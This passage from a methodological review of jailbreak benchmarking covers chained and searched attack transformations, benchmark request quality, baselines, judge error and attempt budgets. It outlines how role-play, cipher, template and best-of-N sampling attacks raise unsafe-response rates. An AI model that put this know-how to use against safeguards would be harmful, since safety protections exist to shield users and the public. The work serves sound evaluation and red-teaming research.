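Some passes may mean little in practice. Prompt injection and obfuscation each scored 0.0% on both GPT models, so together they need only one success to count as an improvement, while a pair that includes fictional framing has to beat a rate between 46.6% and 69.9%. A pair can also pass while succeeding less often than its two parts sent separately. On deepseek-chat, an attacker who sent the gaslighting version and the worked-examples version as two prompts would succeed on about 23% of requests if the two worked independently. That is well above the 16.3%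 that the chain has to beat, though the chain uses one query instead of two.

The classifiers add further error. Those that check for survival averaged 91.67% accuracy on 266 hand-labelled prompts. If their errors are independent, both verdicts on a prompt are right only about 84% of the time. All 266 prompts came from the same harmful request, so accuracy on the other 519 requests could differ. The safety judge agreed with the labels on 94.35% of a public set of 10,798 texts, but these were ordinary content, not replies to chained jailbreaks. If the judge is less accurate on replies in cipher or inside a story, its mistakes will affect some pairs more than others.

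### Combinations that someone chose

Bugnot and colleagues acknowledge that blind chaining is a weak attack. Experienced attackers design the prompt as a whole. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers, and some combine several strategies. Nineteen involve ciphers. A template and an encoding script apply each one without a language model, so no later rewrite can accidentally erase an earlier step. The erasure that Bugnot and colleagues observed may therefore come more from their rewriting model than from the transformations themselves.

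A combination of transformations may not beat its parts. In the student red-teaming challenge in *Guarding the Guardrails*, the most effective pair was prefix injection with objective juxtaposition, which mixes a harmful aim with legitimate ones. The pair succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). Across all combined attacks that used prefix injection, 31.1% succeeded, so the best pair did no better than prefix injection did in general. With only 20 conversations, the pair's true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

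The h4rm3l search of Doumbouya and colleagues offers the strongest apparent case for combining transformations. Across the 10,460 attack programs it generated, the average success rate rose with the number of operations in a program. On 50 requests, the best new program beat the best existing attack by 10 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and by 50 on GPT-4o.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from combining transformations. The search builds on its successes, so later programs may be longer and also better for other reasons, such as better wording in a role-play frame. Nobody removed operations one at a time from the most successful programs to see which operations mattered. The comparison also sets the best of 60 new programs against the best of 22 old attacks, so the new programs have more chances to score high by luck, though luck alone wouldn't produce a gap of 50 points.

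As in the chaining study, good combinations in the h4rm3l results often suited only one model. Programs tuned to Llama-3-70B did not transfer to Llama-3-8B. But the top programs for every target also worked well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

### Searches over styles and tactics

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. In each step, the search takes a prompt from one cell and has a language model rewrite it to fit another, changing the kind of harm and then the style. If a judge finds that the new prompt draws a less safe response than the cell's current prompt, the new prompt replaces it.

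Each cell in the grid pairs a harm with a style, so the method doesn't deliberately stack styles. A prompt may still carry traces of an earlier style from its parent, but its label records only the latest. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. This rate can't be compared with those in the chaining study because it was measured on evolved prompts rather than a fixed list of requests.

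Samvelyan and colleagues tested where the gains came from. The search did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch, and also when it could only revise a prompt within its own cell. Reusing good prompts from other cells therefore helped, but this isn't evidence that combining transformations does. The grid is also hard to study afterwards because it discards every losing prompt. In each cell, *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold.

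WildTeaming comes closer to testing whether combining transformations helps. It draws several tactics at random from its collection and has a language model apply them all in a single rewrite, then discards prompts that have drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent. Because there is only one rewrite, a later transformation can't undo an earlier one. But the instructions let the model skip tactics that don't fit, and WildTeaming doesn't check that each selected tactic appears in the final prompt.

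On GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded on 79.9% of 159 HarmBench requests and PAIR on 78.6%, practically a tie. WildTeaming found more varied attacks, scoring 60.1 against PAIR's 44.9 on a measure of how often a method finds up to five different working attacks in 30 tries. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that using four tactics, with one fixed and the rest random, worked best, but that comparison used only 41 requests. Letting all the tactics vary lowered the success rate from 95.1% to 92.7%, a difference of one request.

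Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. They used WildTeaming's random selection for 10,000 attempts with one tactic per prompt and another 10,000 with three. Against Mistral-7B, one tactic produced 2,521 successes and three produced 2,503. Against Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 1,830 and 1,771. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so adding two random tactics had no detectable effect.

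Zymet and colleagues then replaced random selection with a small neural network that learns from each result which instructions are likely to work. With one tactic, successes against Llama-3.3-70B rose from 1,830 to 5,579. Some of that gain must come from easier requests, because the network chooses the harmful request as well as the tactic. They suspect that the models they attacked are better defended against certain kinds of request than against certain tactics.

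Even with learned selection, combining three tactics produced 3,711 successes against the same model, a third fewer than using one. Zymet and colleagues think the network learns more slowly when it has more inputs. However, the successful attacks covered 2,725 different requests, compared with 1,900 for one tactic. This is a reason for testers to combine tactics when looking for many different weaknesses, but not when trying to get the highest success rate.

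## Choosing the harmful requests and measuring the baseline

A success rate can rise simply because the requests are easier. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, sent the requests from two common lists, AdvBench and HarmBench, to the same ten models without transforming them. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 3.86% of the AdvBench requests and 10.55% of the HarmBench requests. Grok 4's rate was 17.87% on AdvBench and 36% on HarmBench, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 1.93% and 11%.

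Chouldechova and colleagues treat a list of harmful requests as a stand-in for a wider distribution of such requests, so the list's success rate is informative only about that distribution. Most lists consist of the requests their compilers thought to include, and few are random samples from any distribution.

### Harmless requests on a harmful list

Chu and colleagues tested their 17 attacks on 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories based on the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. They took some requests from earlier sets and generated others, and two people checked that each one violated the policy for its category. Even with no attack applied, the requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% on Vicuna 7B. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate was 80% or more.

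Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests behind these rates and concluded that complying with many of them wouldn't break any provider's policy under any reasonable reading. Their adult-content examples ask for advice on dating apps, an explanation of how subscription sites charge, and an account of how creators manage their public profiles. A judge that treats any helpful answer as a success will count an ordinary reply to these requests as a jailbreak, so rates like these don't necessarily mean that the models are very unsafe.

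Chouldechova and colleagues also compared the ten "political activities" requests with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly break the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. Most of the requests asked whether the model could do something prohibited, such as writing targeted campaign material, but didn't give it enough detail to do so. Two never mentioned politics, and Llama 3 interpreted one of those as being about marketing. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

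The ten verdicts are one team's reading of a policy that also forbids "facilitating" political campaigning, which is a vague term. The team gives no count for all 160 requests, so the share of harmless ones is unknown. A moderate share would be enough to distort the results, though. Suppose a fraction $h$ of the list is harmless, the model always answers those requests, and the judge counts every answer as a success. If the model also answers a fraction $r$ of the truly harmful requests, the measured rate is

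$$h+(1-h)\,r.$$

With $h=0.3$ and $r=0.02$, this gives 31.4%, about the rate Chu and colleagues measured for Llama 2. A reader would think the model had failed on nearly one in three harmful requests, when it had failed on only one in fifty.

A related problem in comparing categories is that nobody has matched the difficulty of their requests. If the adult-content questions are mild and the hate-speech questions extreme, a model will look weaker on adult content regardless of how it was trained.

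The best remedy is to have people check each request against written rules before the test and record which rule an answer would break. A high success rate without a jailbreak is a reason to review a request, but not to delete it automatically. Some of those answers are real safety failures, and deleting every request that a model answered would make the baseline zero.

### Duplicates and giveaway wording

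AdvBench has a different weakness, which is that many of its requests are nearly the same. Chu and colleagues counted 24 requests about bombs among its 520. Golchin and Wetter measured the repetition more generally by converting each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, where 1 is the maximum, more than 45% of the requests had a near-duplicate. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal-sized sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at the same threshold.

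Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group with a similarity above 0.9, which left 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests. Duplicates let a few topics dominate the average and make a result look more precise than it is. For a success rate near 10%, 520 independent requests give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If near-duplicates always succeed or fail together, the error is closer to the 2.1 points that 207 requests would give.

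Many requests in both sets contain phrases that reveal a harmful purpose, such as a mention of theft or a wish not to get caught. Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers seldom write like this. A model could refuse such requests because of those phrases alone, so a low baseline may partly reflect the wording. A mutator may also look like a strong attack when its paraphrase merely drops those phrases.

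### Topics that a list leaves out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks their designers had defined in advance. Only 34% documented their known blind spots.

A narrow list of harmful requests can be a sensible choice if its designers say that it is narrow. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a 2026 test limited to requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, which could cause especially serious harm. The estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models. But the resulting ranking is a poor guide to how the models handle fraud or harassment, because developers defend some topics much more heavily than others. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten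 minutes for other harmful content.

### Requests that models may have trained on

Developers can train on any public list of harmful requests, either deliberately or because it was in text collected from the internet. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a developer who adds a benchmark to the training data between two versions of a model. Running the same test on both versions then no longer gives a valid comparison.

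Researchers also use these lists openly to train defences. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) built its jailbreak training data from HarmBench and used other sets for testing. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained on 100 HarmBench requests and tested on a separate 100. This split prevents exact repetition, but both halves share one source and style, so the result may not carry over to requests written by someone else. *HARC* (2026) checked for overlap and reports that one comparison method's training data shared topics with the test attacks but no exact prompts. A check for exact matches would miss the near-duplicates that are common in AdvBench.

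Training on public prompts can inflate results, but it is hard to say by how much. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which screen prompts for a chat model. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy was 91.0% on public prompts and 33.8% on 145 new ones, a gap of 57.2 points, compared with only 6.5 points for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Training on the public prompts could explain part of the difference, but the new prompts may also have been harder to recognise as harmful, because many posed as business or research requests.

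### Subtracting the baseline

A paired test separates the effect of a transformation from what the model would have done anyway. The tester sends each request to the model in plain form, then sends the transformed version to the same model under the same settings. One judge grades both responses by the same standard. MLCommons introduced a summary of the result, the resilience gap, in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. If $b$ is the unsafe-response rate for plain requests and $a$ is the rate under attack,

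$$\text{resilience gap}=(1-b)-(1-a)=a-b.$$

Suppose two models both give unsafe responses to 20% of transformed requests. Model A does so for 2% of plain requests and model B for 17%, so the transformations raise the rate by 18 points for A and 3 points for B. An attacker using these transformations would do equally well against either model, but someone who asked for harmful help in plain language would succeed far more often with B. The difference between the rates shows how much protection the attack removed, and B's is smaller because B had less protection to begin with, not because it is the better choice. A report therefore needs both rates as well as their difference.

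The gap can also hide changes in opposite directions. If an attack turns 15 of 100 safe responses unsafe and 5 unsafe ones safe, the gap is 10 points, the same as if it had turned 10 unsafe and none safe. Saving each pair of verdicts lets a tester tell these cases apart. It also gives the correct standard error. For $n$ independent pairs, where a share $u$ become unsafe and a share $d$ become safe, it is

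$$\sqrt{\frac{u+d-(u-d)^2}{n}},$$

or about 4.4 points in the first case and 3.0 in the second.

### The MLCommons benchmark

Maple and colleagues applied the paired design to eight open-weight models in version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark. They chose the most downloaded eligible models, taking at most one per company in each of two size classes. Three models had at most 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and five were larger.

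The 264 requests cover eleven hazards, 24 for each. Maple and colleagues started from a public practice set of about 12,000 requests and tried them on twelve models. They kept requests that had drawn at least two unsafe responses, then favoured those that most models had handled safely. Two reviewers made the final choice from the top 75 for each hazard.

This procedure avoids requests that are obviously harmless or that every model answers, but it also affects the baseline. A request that drew exactly two unsafe responses from the twelve models has a baseline rate of about 17%, and many of the chosen requests were probably close to that, so the baseline doesn't estimate how often these models fail on ordinary harmful requests. The plain versions were also selected for drawing unsafe responses, while the transformed versions were not, which may make the gap between them smaller.

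Maple and colleagues left one of their twelve attacks out of the results because their judge could not assess it reliably. They chose the settings for each attack by trying them on three models with about 15 separate requests. One of those models, Qwen2.5-7B, was also a target, and it had helped generate the prompts for one attack. They found the overlap after running the test. They warn that the model's gap may be too high, though removing the affected attack would not change the model's grade.

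The judge gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most hazards, a 2 on either score makes the response unsafe, so a response can count as unsafe even if it would be useless to an attacker.

Across all models and the eleven remaining attacks, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The results varied considerably by hazard:

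| Hazard | Gap (points) | Plain, unsafe (%) | Under attack, unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
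| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |

The baselines range from about 2% to 20%, but under attack every hazard falls between about 15% and 23%. Maple and colleagues suggest that the attacks reduce refusals most for the hazards that models refuse most often without an attack. The baselines are rough, however, because each rests on 24 requests to eight models, or 192 responses. The 1.56% for violent crimes represents only three responses. For sexual content, the standard error of the baseline alone is about 2.9 points, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance.

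Role-play and template attacks had the highest unsafe-response rate, at 35.7%, followed by attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, at 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct overrides and both kinds of small textual change had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. The baseline rate, measured on plain requests, was 11.08%, so these weaker attacks may have added very little.

The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies, given the overall average, that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. With only eight models, size may not be the reason for the difference. In the earlier version 0.5, safety fell by a larger average of 19.81 points, and 35 of the 39 text models received lower grades under attack, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. The smaller gap in version 1.0 is not evidence of progress, because the models, requests,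 attacks and judge all changed.

### Three models that looked safer under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses to transformed requests than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but can't tell which is correct.

The models may have given harmless replies to some transformed prompts because they didn't understand them. This is a familiar problem with encodings, but it seems less likely to be the main reason here, since large, recent models should be able to follow most role-play and structured prompts.

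They may instead have recognised the jailbreak itself. A developer can train a model to refuse anything that looks like a known attack, whatever it asks for. This helps protect against those attacks, but the model might also refuse a harmless request in the same format and still answer a harmful one in a new format. Maple and colleagues say they may later test refusals of the format and of the content separately. A simple way to do so would be to send harmless requests in the same formats, as with Base64.

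The judge may also have missed unsafe responses that were encoded or otherwise disguised. In that case, the results would understate attack success most for the models best able to reply in the requested format. Researchers could check this by decoding and grading a sample of the responses marked safe.

Some of the small gaps may be due to chance. Each model's baseline comes from 264 responses, so a rate near 11% has a 95% margin of error of about four points. GPT-OSS 120B's 3.3-point gap is uncertain for the same reason.

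### What the judge's errors do to the gap

Maple and colleagues compared their judge's labels with human labels on 859 responses from 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 models. The judge labelled 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. They had tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, which tends to increase false alarms.

The human labels are also somewhat limited. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses, with an agreement score of 0.88 on the final verdict, but one person labelled the rest. The labelled set did not include two of the benchmark's attacks.

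The 37.9% cannot apply to the whole benchmark. If $\alpha$ is the true unsafe rate, a judge with these errors would on average report

$$0.836\,\alpha+0.379\,(1-\alpha),$$

which is never below 37.9%. The benchmark reported 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled responses must therefore have been harder to judge than most, and the judge's error rates on the actual results are unknown.

Using one judge for both conditions doesn't solve this, because its errors may differ between plain and transformed prompts. In a hypothetical case, 5% of responses are unsafe in both conditions and the judge catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags 6% of the safe responses to plain prompts and 14% of the safe responses to transformed ones, it will report rates of 10.7% and 18.3%. These rates are close to the MLCommons result, even though safety hasn't changed. Errors in the other direction could hide a larger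 gap. Maple and colleagues grade models relative to a reference model to cancel shared errors, but they acknowledge that errors may vary between models and attacks. A human-labelled sample from each condition would give a much better estimate of the true gap.

### Whether to publish the attacks

Publishing the prompts lets other people check the work. Chouldechova and colleagues could find the harmless political questions only because Chu and colleagues had released their list. JailbreakBench requires researchers to release the attacks they submit, as Maple and colleagues note. Readers can then run the transformed prompts on a new model and check whether they still express the original request.

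Publication also gives working attacks to people who want to misuse them. This is especially concerning for open-weight models, because developers can't fix copies people have already downloaded. Developers may also train against the published prompts, which improves scores without necessarily making the models safer against anything else. MLCommons (2026) cites BenchRisk, a scheme for rating benchmarks, in which 26 benchmarks had a median longevity score of 5 out of 100. The main MLCommons safety benchmark, which keeps its official test prompts private, scored 75. This supports keeping prompts private, but several people who wrote BenchRisk also worked on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, so the rating is less independent than MLCommons suggests.

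For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues published the taxonomy, the scoring rules, the judge's error rates and results averaged across models. They withheld the attacks' names, the transformed prompts, the code and the details of the judge. Authorised auditors can see the full records, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations. Maple and colleagues also withheld each model's results by hazard because they could not yet give margins of error that accounted for the judge's errors.

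Most outsiders therefore can't investigate the three negative gaps. The plain requests, however, came from a public set, so a model may have learned to refuse them without training on the attacks. That would lower its baseline and make its gap look larger. Maple and colleagues plan to draw future requests from the private set.

Replacing the prompts regularly is a possible compromise. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) runs existing attacks on four small development models, selects the prompts that work best, and uses the same selection to test every model. Testers can repeat the process when the prompts become outdated. Prompts selected only for success had an average success rate of 81.8% on ten other models. Choosing prompts more evenly across the requests lowered that to 73.3% but distinguished the models better, with non-overlapping confidence intervals for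 84.4% of model pairs instead of 71.1%. Scores on a new set of prompts can't be compared with earlier scores unless the tester runs some of the same models on both sets.

Private testing helps protect users only if developers learn about the weaknesses it finds. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies.

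## Fixing the number of attempts

An attack success rate is usually the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, so it rises when the tester allows more attempts per request, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. A reader comparing two rates therefore needs to know how many attempts each test allowed and what counted as an attempt.

### One request, many attempts

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is

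$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If attempts are independent and $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392, although the chance per attempt stays the same.

Attempts are not independent in some common set-ups. At temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so resending an identical prompt barely raises the chance of success. PAIR revises its prompt after each failure, so its chance of success changes from one attempt to the next.

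When a transformation is random, a tester can try again with a new rewrite of the request or sample another response to the same rewrite. Suppose half the possible rewrites of a request always work and the other half never do. Trying two random rewrites then succeeds at least once 75% of the time, but sampling two responses to one rewrite does so only 50% of the time. For this reason, *Escaping Alignment* treats rewrites and responses as separate budgets, and a report should give both the number of rewrites and the number of responses to each.

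### When requests differ in difficulty

The formula describes a single request, and putting a list's average $p$ into it overstates best-of-K success whenever the requests have different success rates. For example, two lists of 100 requests can both have an average one-shot success rate of 1%. If every request on the first list has a 1% chance per attempt, the attack will have succeeded on about 98 of them after 392 attempts on each. If ten requests on the second list have a 10% chance and the other 90 have none, the attack soon succeeds on those ten but never on the rest.

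Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, it fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts, because a small share of very hard requests remained after the easier ones had succeeded. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where every request succeeded within the allowed attempts and the average chance of failure therefore fell faster.

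Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a forecast. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If a tester has measured the success rate after $n$ attempts, the rate after a larger number $N$ is then approximately

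$$\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ describes how many very hard requests the list contains. With $\alpha=0.4$, ten times as many attempts would leave about 40% of the remaining requests unbroken.

This method used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points across three attacks, two models and two judges. The simple formula, applied to each request's observed rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. One weakness of the formula is that it estimates $p$ as zero for a request with no successes in 100 attempts, and so predicts that the request will never succeed.

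Attacks also gain from extra attempts at different rates, so the number of attempts can change which one looks better. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM, according to one of the judges.

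*Escaping Alignment* disputes the power law. In its data, the exponent changes as attempts increase, and a different distribution of difficulty predicts results at 10,000 attempts from results at 100 or fewer. Most of those experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing the text, so the finding may not fully apply to ordinary mutators. Extrapolating tenfold seems reasonable with either curve, but a forecast for a million attempts would depend heavily on which one is used.

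### Two rates with different estimands

Two success rates also estimate different quantities when their limits on attempts differ. Chouldechova and colleagues show this by analyzing a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation scored 89% and GCG 31%, and the paper that introduced Generation Exploitation concluded that it was more effective.

Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies how the model samples its answer. For each request, it tried 49 sampling settings and drew eight responses from each, for a total of 392. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge graded it. For GCG, the optimised-suffix attack, the same paper ran 500 search steps and generated one response with the final suffix.

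For a request $P$ drawn at random from the kind under study, the two estimands are roughly

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{GCG}}=\Pr\left[J(R;P)=1\right],\qquad \alpha_{\mathrm{GE}}=\Pr\left[\max_{1\le j\le 392}J(R_j;P)=1\right].$$

Here $R$ is the single response to the GCG prompt, and $R_1,\dots,R_{392}$ are the responses collected by Generation Exploitation. The second expression is written as if the judge had graded all 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the scoring model to choose one response instead made only a modest difference.

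A request with a 1% chance of success per response would almost always count as a success under the second definition and almost never under the first. So the gap between 89% and 31% doesn't establish which attack is better. Generation Exploitation could still be better, but testing that would require giving GCG a similar number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest grading responses to 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produces during its search.

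They also tested whether the sampling settings themselves made the model less safe. They added two higher temperatures to the original settings and drew 49 responses per setting for each of 100 requests. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

The explanation is that at higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but an even larger number went from almost no chance of success to a small one. In a hypothetical example, a model that answers one of two requests 40% of the time and never answers the other has a one-shot rate of 20%, and more attempts can't raise the overall success rate above 50%. If it instead answers each request 20% of the time, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but 49 attempts will almost certainly succeed on both.

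### A ranking that reversed

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 requests from a subset of AdvBench without near-duplicates. In the main test, the attacks were allowed different numbers of responses per request. DeepInception, a nested science-fiction template, got one, PAIR up to nine, and a rewriting attack up to 25, from five separate searches of up to five rounds each.

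They then changed the protocol for two of the attacks on Vicuna, with these results under their Qwen3 judge:

| Attack | Original protocol | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% (one response) | 66% (five responses) |
| Rewriting | 64% (five searches) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

DeepInception went from 32 points behind to 50 points ahead. The exact figures are rough because they come from 50 requests with no repeated runs, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

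The number of responses can't by itself explain the reversal. For DeepInception, the change only meant more attempts per request. If every request had a 32% chance of success per attempt, 85% would succeed within five attempts. DeepInception's rate was lower than that, so some requests were probably much harder than others. For rewriting, the change also removed four of the five starting points. Each revision builds on the previous one, so a search that starts badly may stay bad, and five rounds of one search aren't equivalent to five fresh attempts.

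A rough calculation suggests that the starting points mattered a lot. If one search had a 16% chance on every request, five independent searches would succeed on about 58%, not far from the original 64%. Nguyen and colleagues did not run a single search for 25 rounds, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

The choice of responses to grade may matter too. Under the original protocol, the final judge graded only the last revision from each rewriting search, or five of up to 25 responses. If the revised test kept that rule, the judge graded five responses from DeepInception and only one from rewriting, even though both had a limit of five.

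### Resending the plain request

Since repetition alone can raise a success rate, an attack that gets K attempts should be compared with a baseline that also gets K. Chouldechova and colleagues built such a baseline using the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks. They sent each request, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at temperature 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original comparison, LAA, scored 88% on this model with a similar number of attempts, and most of the others scored below 60%.

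The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap between 83% and 88% means little. Many of the 160 requests were also harmless or borderline, which makes success without a jailbreak easier, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about how safe current models are. It is better evidence that a best-of-50 score of 60% or even 80% doesn't show that a jailbreak works unless the tester has also sent the plain requests 50 times each.

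Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with more clearly harmful requests and an ordinary temperature. They sent each of their 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. None of these requests had succeeded in the main test, which used one response each. With 100 responses each, between 50% and 100% of the requests succeeded at least once, depending on the judge. In an informal check by hand, about 42% did.

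These results are compatible. If every request had the same chance of success, a 42% success rate after 100 attempts would imply about a 0.5% chance per attempt. A one-shot test of 50 requests would then produce no successes about three times in four. Finding no successes in a small one-shot test is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist jailbreaks when millions of people query it, or when one person can query it thousands of times.

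Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. They present this as a hypothesis because some of the extra successes may be incoherent text that the judge passed by mistake. Every extra response gives the judge another chance to make that mistake, as in a search that stops at the first apparent success.

Repeated attempts also seem to achieve less against newer models, at least in short runs. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave Best-of-N jailbreaking 20 attempts at each of 100 JailbreakBench requests. It succeeded on 7% of the requests against GPT-5, 2% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models ran at temperature 0, so all the variety came from the prompts.

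### Choosing what to hold equal

The simplest rule is to give every attack the same number of responses from the target model. He and colleagues allowed each of 11 attacks up to 100 responses per request. They counted refusals, blocked replies and warm-up responses, and counted each response in a batch separately. They argue that the response is the fairest common unit for black-box attacks, because every attack has to query the target, anyone can count the queries, and a provider may limit or ban an account that sends too many.

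The ranking still depended on the response limit. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N 60.5% to 43.5% after five responses but trailed it 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. CodeAttack, a fixed set of eight handwritten templates that present the request as a coding task, did surprisingly well. It averaged 90.7% across five models with at most eight responses per request, while Best-of-N averaged 81.3% with up to 100.

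However, a limit on the target's responses ignores work done outside the target model. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and nests it in another task, needed only 3.9 responses on average, counting failures, partly because it may call its attacker model several times before sending anything to the target. He et al. therefore report attacker calls separately. They acknowledge that their count leaves out message length, the price of using the model and the human effort to write templates.

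Equal computation brings some of this work into the total. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where analysts ask how much effort it takes to break a system as well as whether anyone can. They measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. For a model with $N$ parameters processing $L$ tokens, they estimate

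$$C\approx 2NL$$

operations, and they charge about twice as much for computing a gradient. They add the costs of the target, the attacker model and the judge, then find the average computation at which an attack first succeeds on half the requests.

On Qwen3-4B, PAIR succeeded on 98% of requests after ten queries, compared with 86% for a set of simple templates, so it looks better for an attacker with a limited number of queries. The templates look better for an attacker with limited hardware, because they reached 50% success with 21.2 trillion operations per request, while PAIR needed 31.3 trillion. GCG did not reach 50% on this model within the limit.

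The published totals seem to omit much of the judge's computation. By the formula, the 8-billion-parameter judge would use about 32 trillion operations to read 2,000 tokens, roughly the length that Ehghaghi and colleagues report for each verdict. That is more than the whole total for the templates. Including the judge's computation would bring the two attacks closer together if they needed similar numbers of verdicts. As He and colleagues point out, outsiders also generally can't calculate how many operations a closed commercial model uses.

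Giving each attack the same amount of money or time comes closest to the choice a real attacker faces. Human labour, long prompts and several kinds of model can all be included in one total. But prices and hardware change quickly, so a comparison in dollars goes out of date sooner than one based on the number of responses.

A curve of success against budget avoids choosing a single limit. The tester records the attempt at which each request first succeeded, then plots the share of requests broken after one attempt, two attempts and so on. For independent attempts there is a more precise method. If a request had $c$ successes in $n$ saved responses, the estimated chance of at least one success in $K$ of them is

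$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\bigg/\binom{n}{K},\qquad K\le n.$$

With three successes in 100 responses, for example, the estimate for ten attempts is 27%. Averaging these estimates over the requests gives the success rate for every number of attempts up to $n$ without further queries. This method requires the tester to keep sampling after a success, and it doesn't apply to searches such as PAIR, in which the order of attempts matters.

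A curve can understate how well a search does with few attempts. A search built for 100 attempts may spend its first few exploring, so it might score higher after five if it were tuned for a limit of five. Testers interested in low limits should rerun the search with settings suited to them. For most model tests, a sensible minimum is to report the one-shot rate and a curve up to a stated limit, with a second curve for the plain requests under the same sampling settings.

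### Reporting the spread over settings

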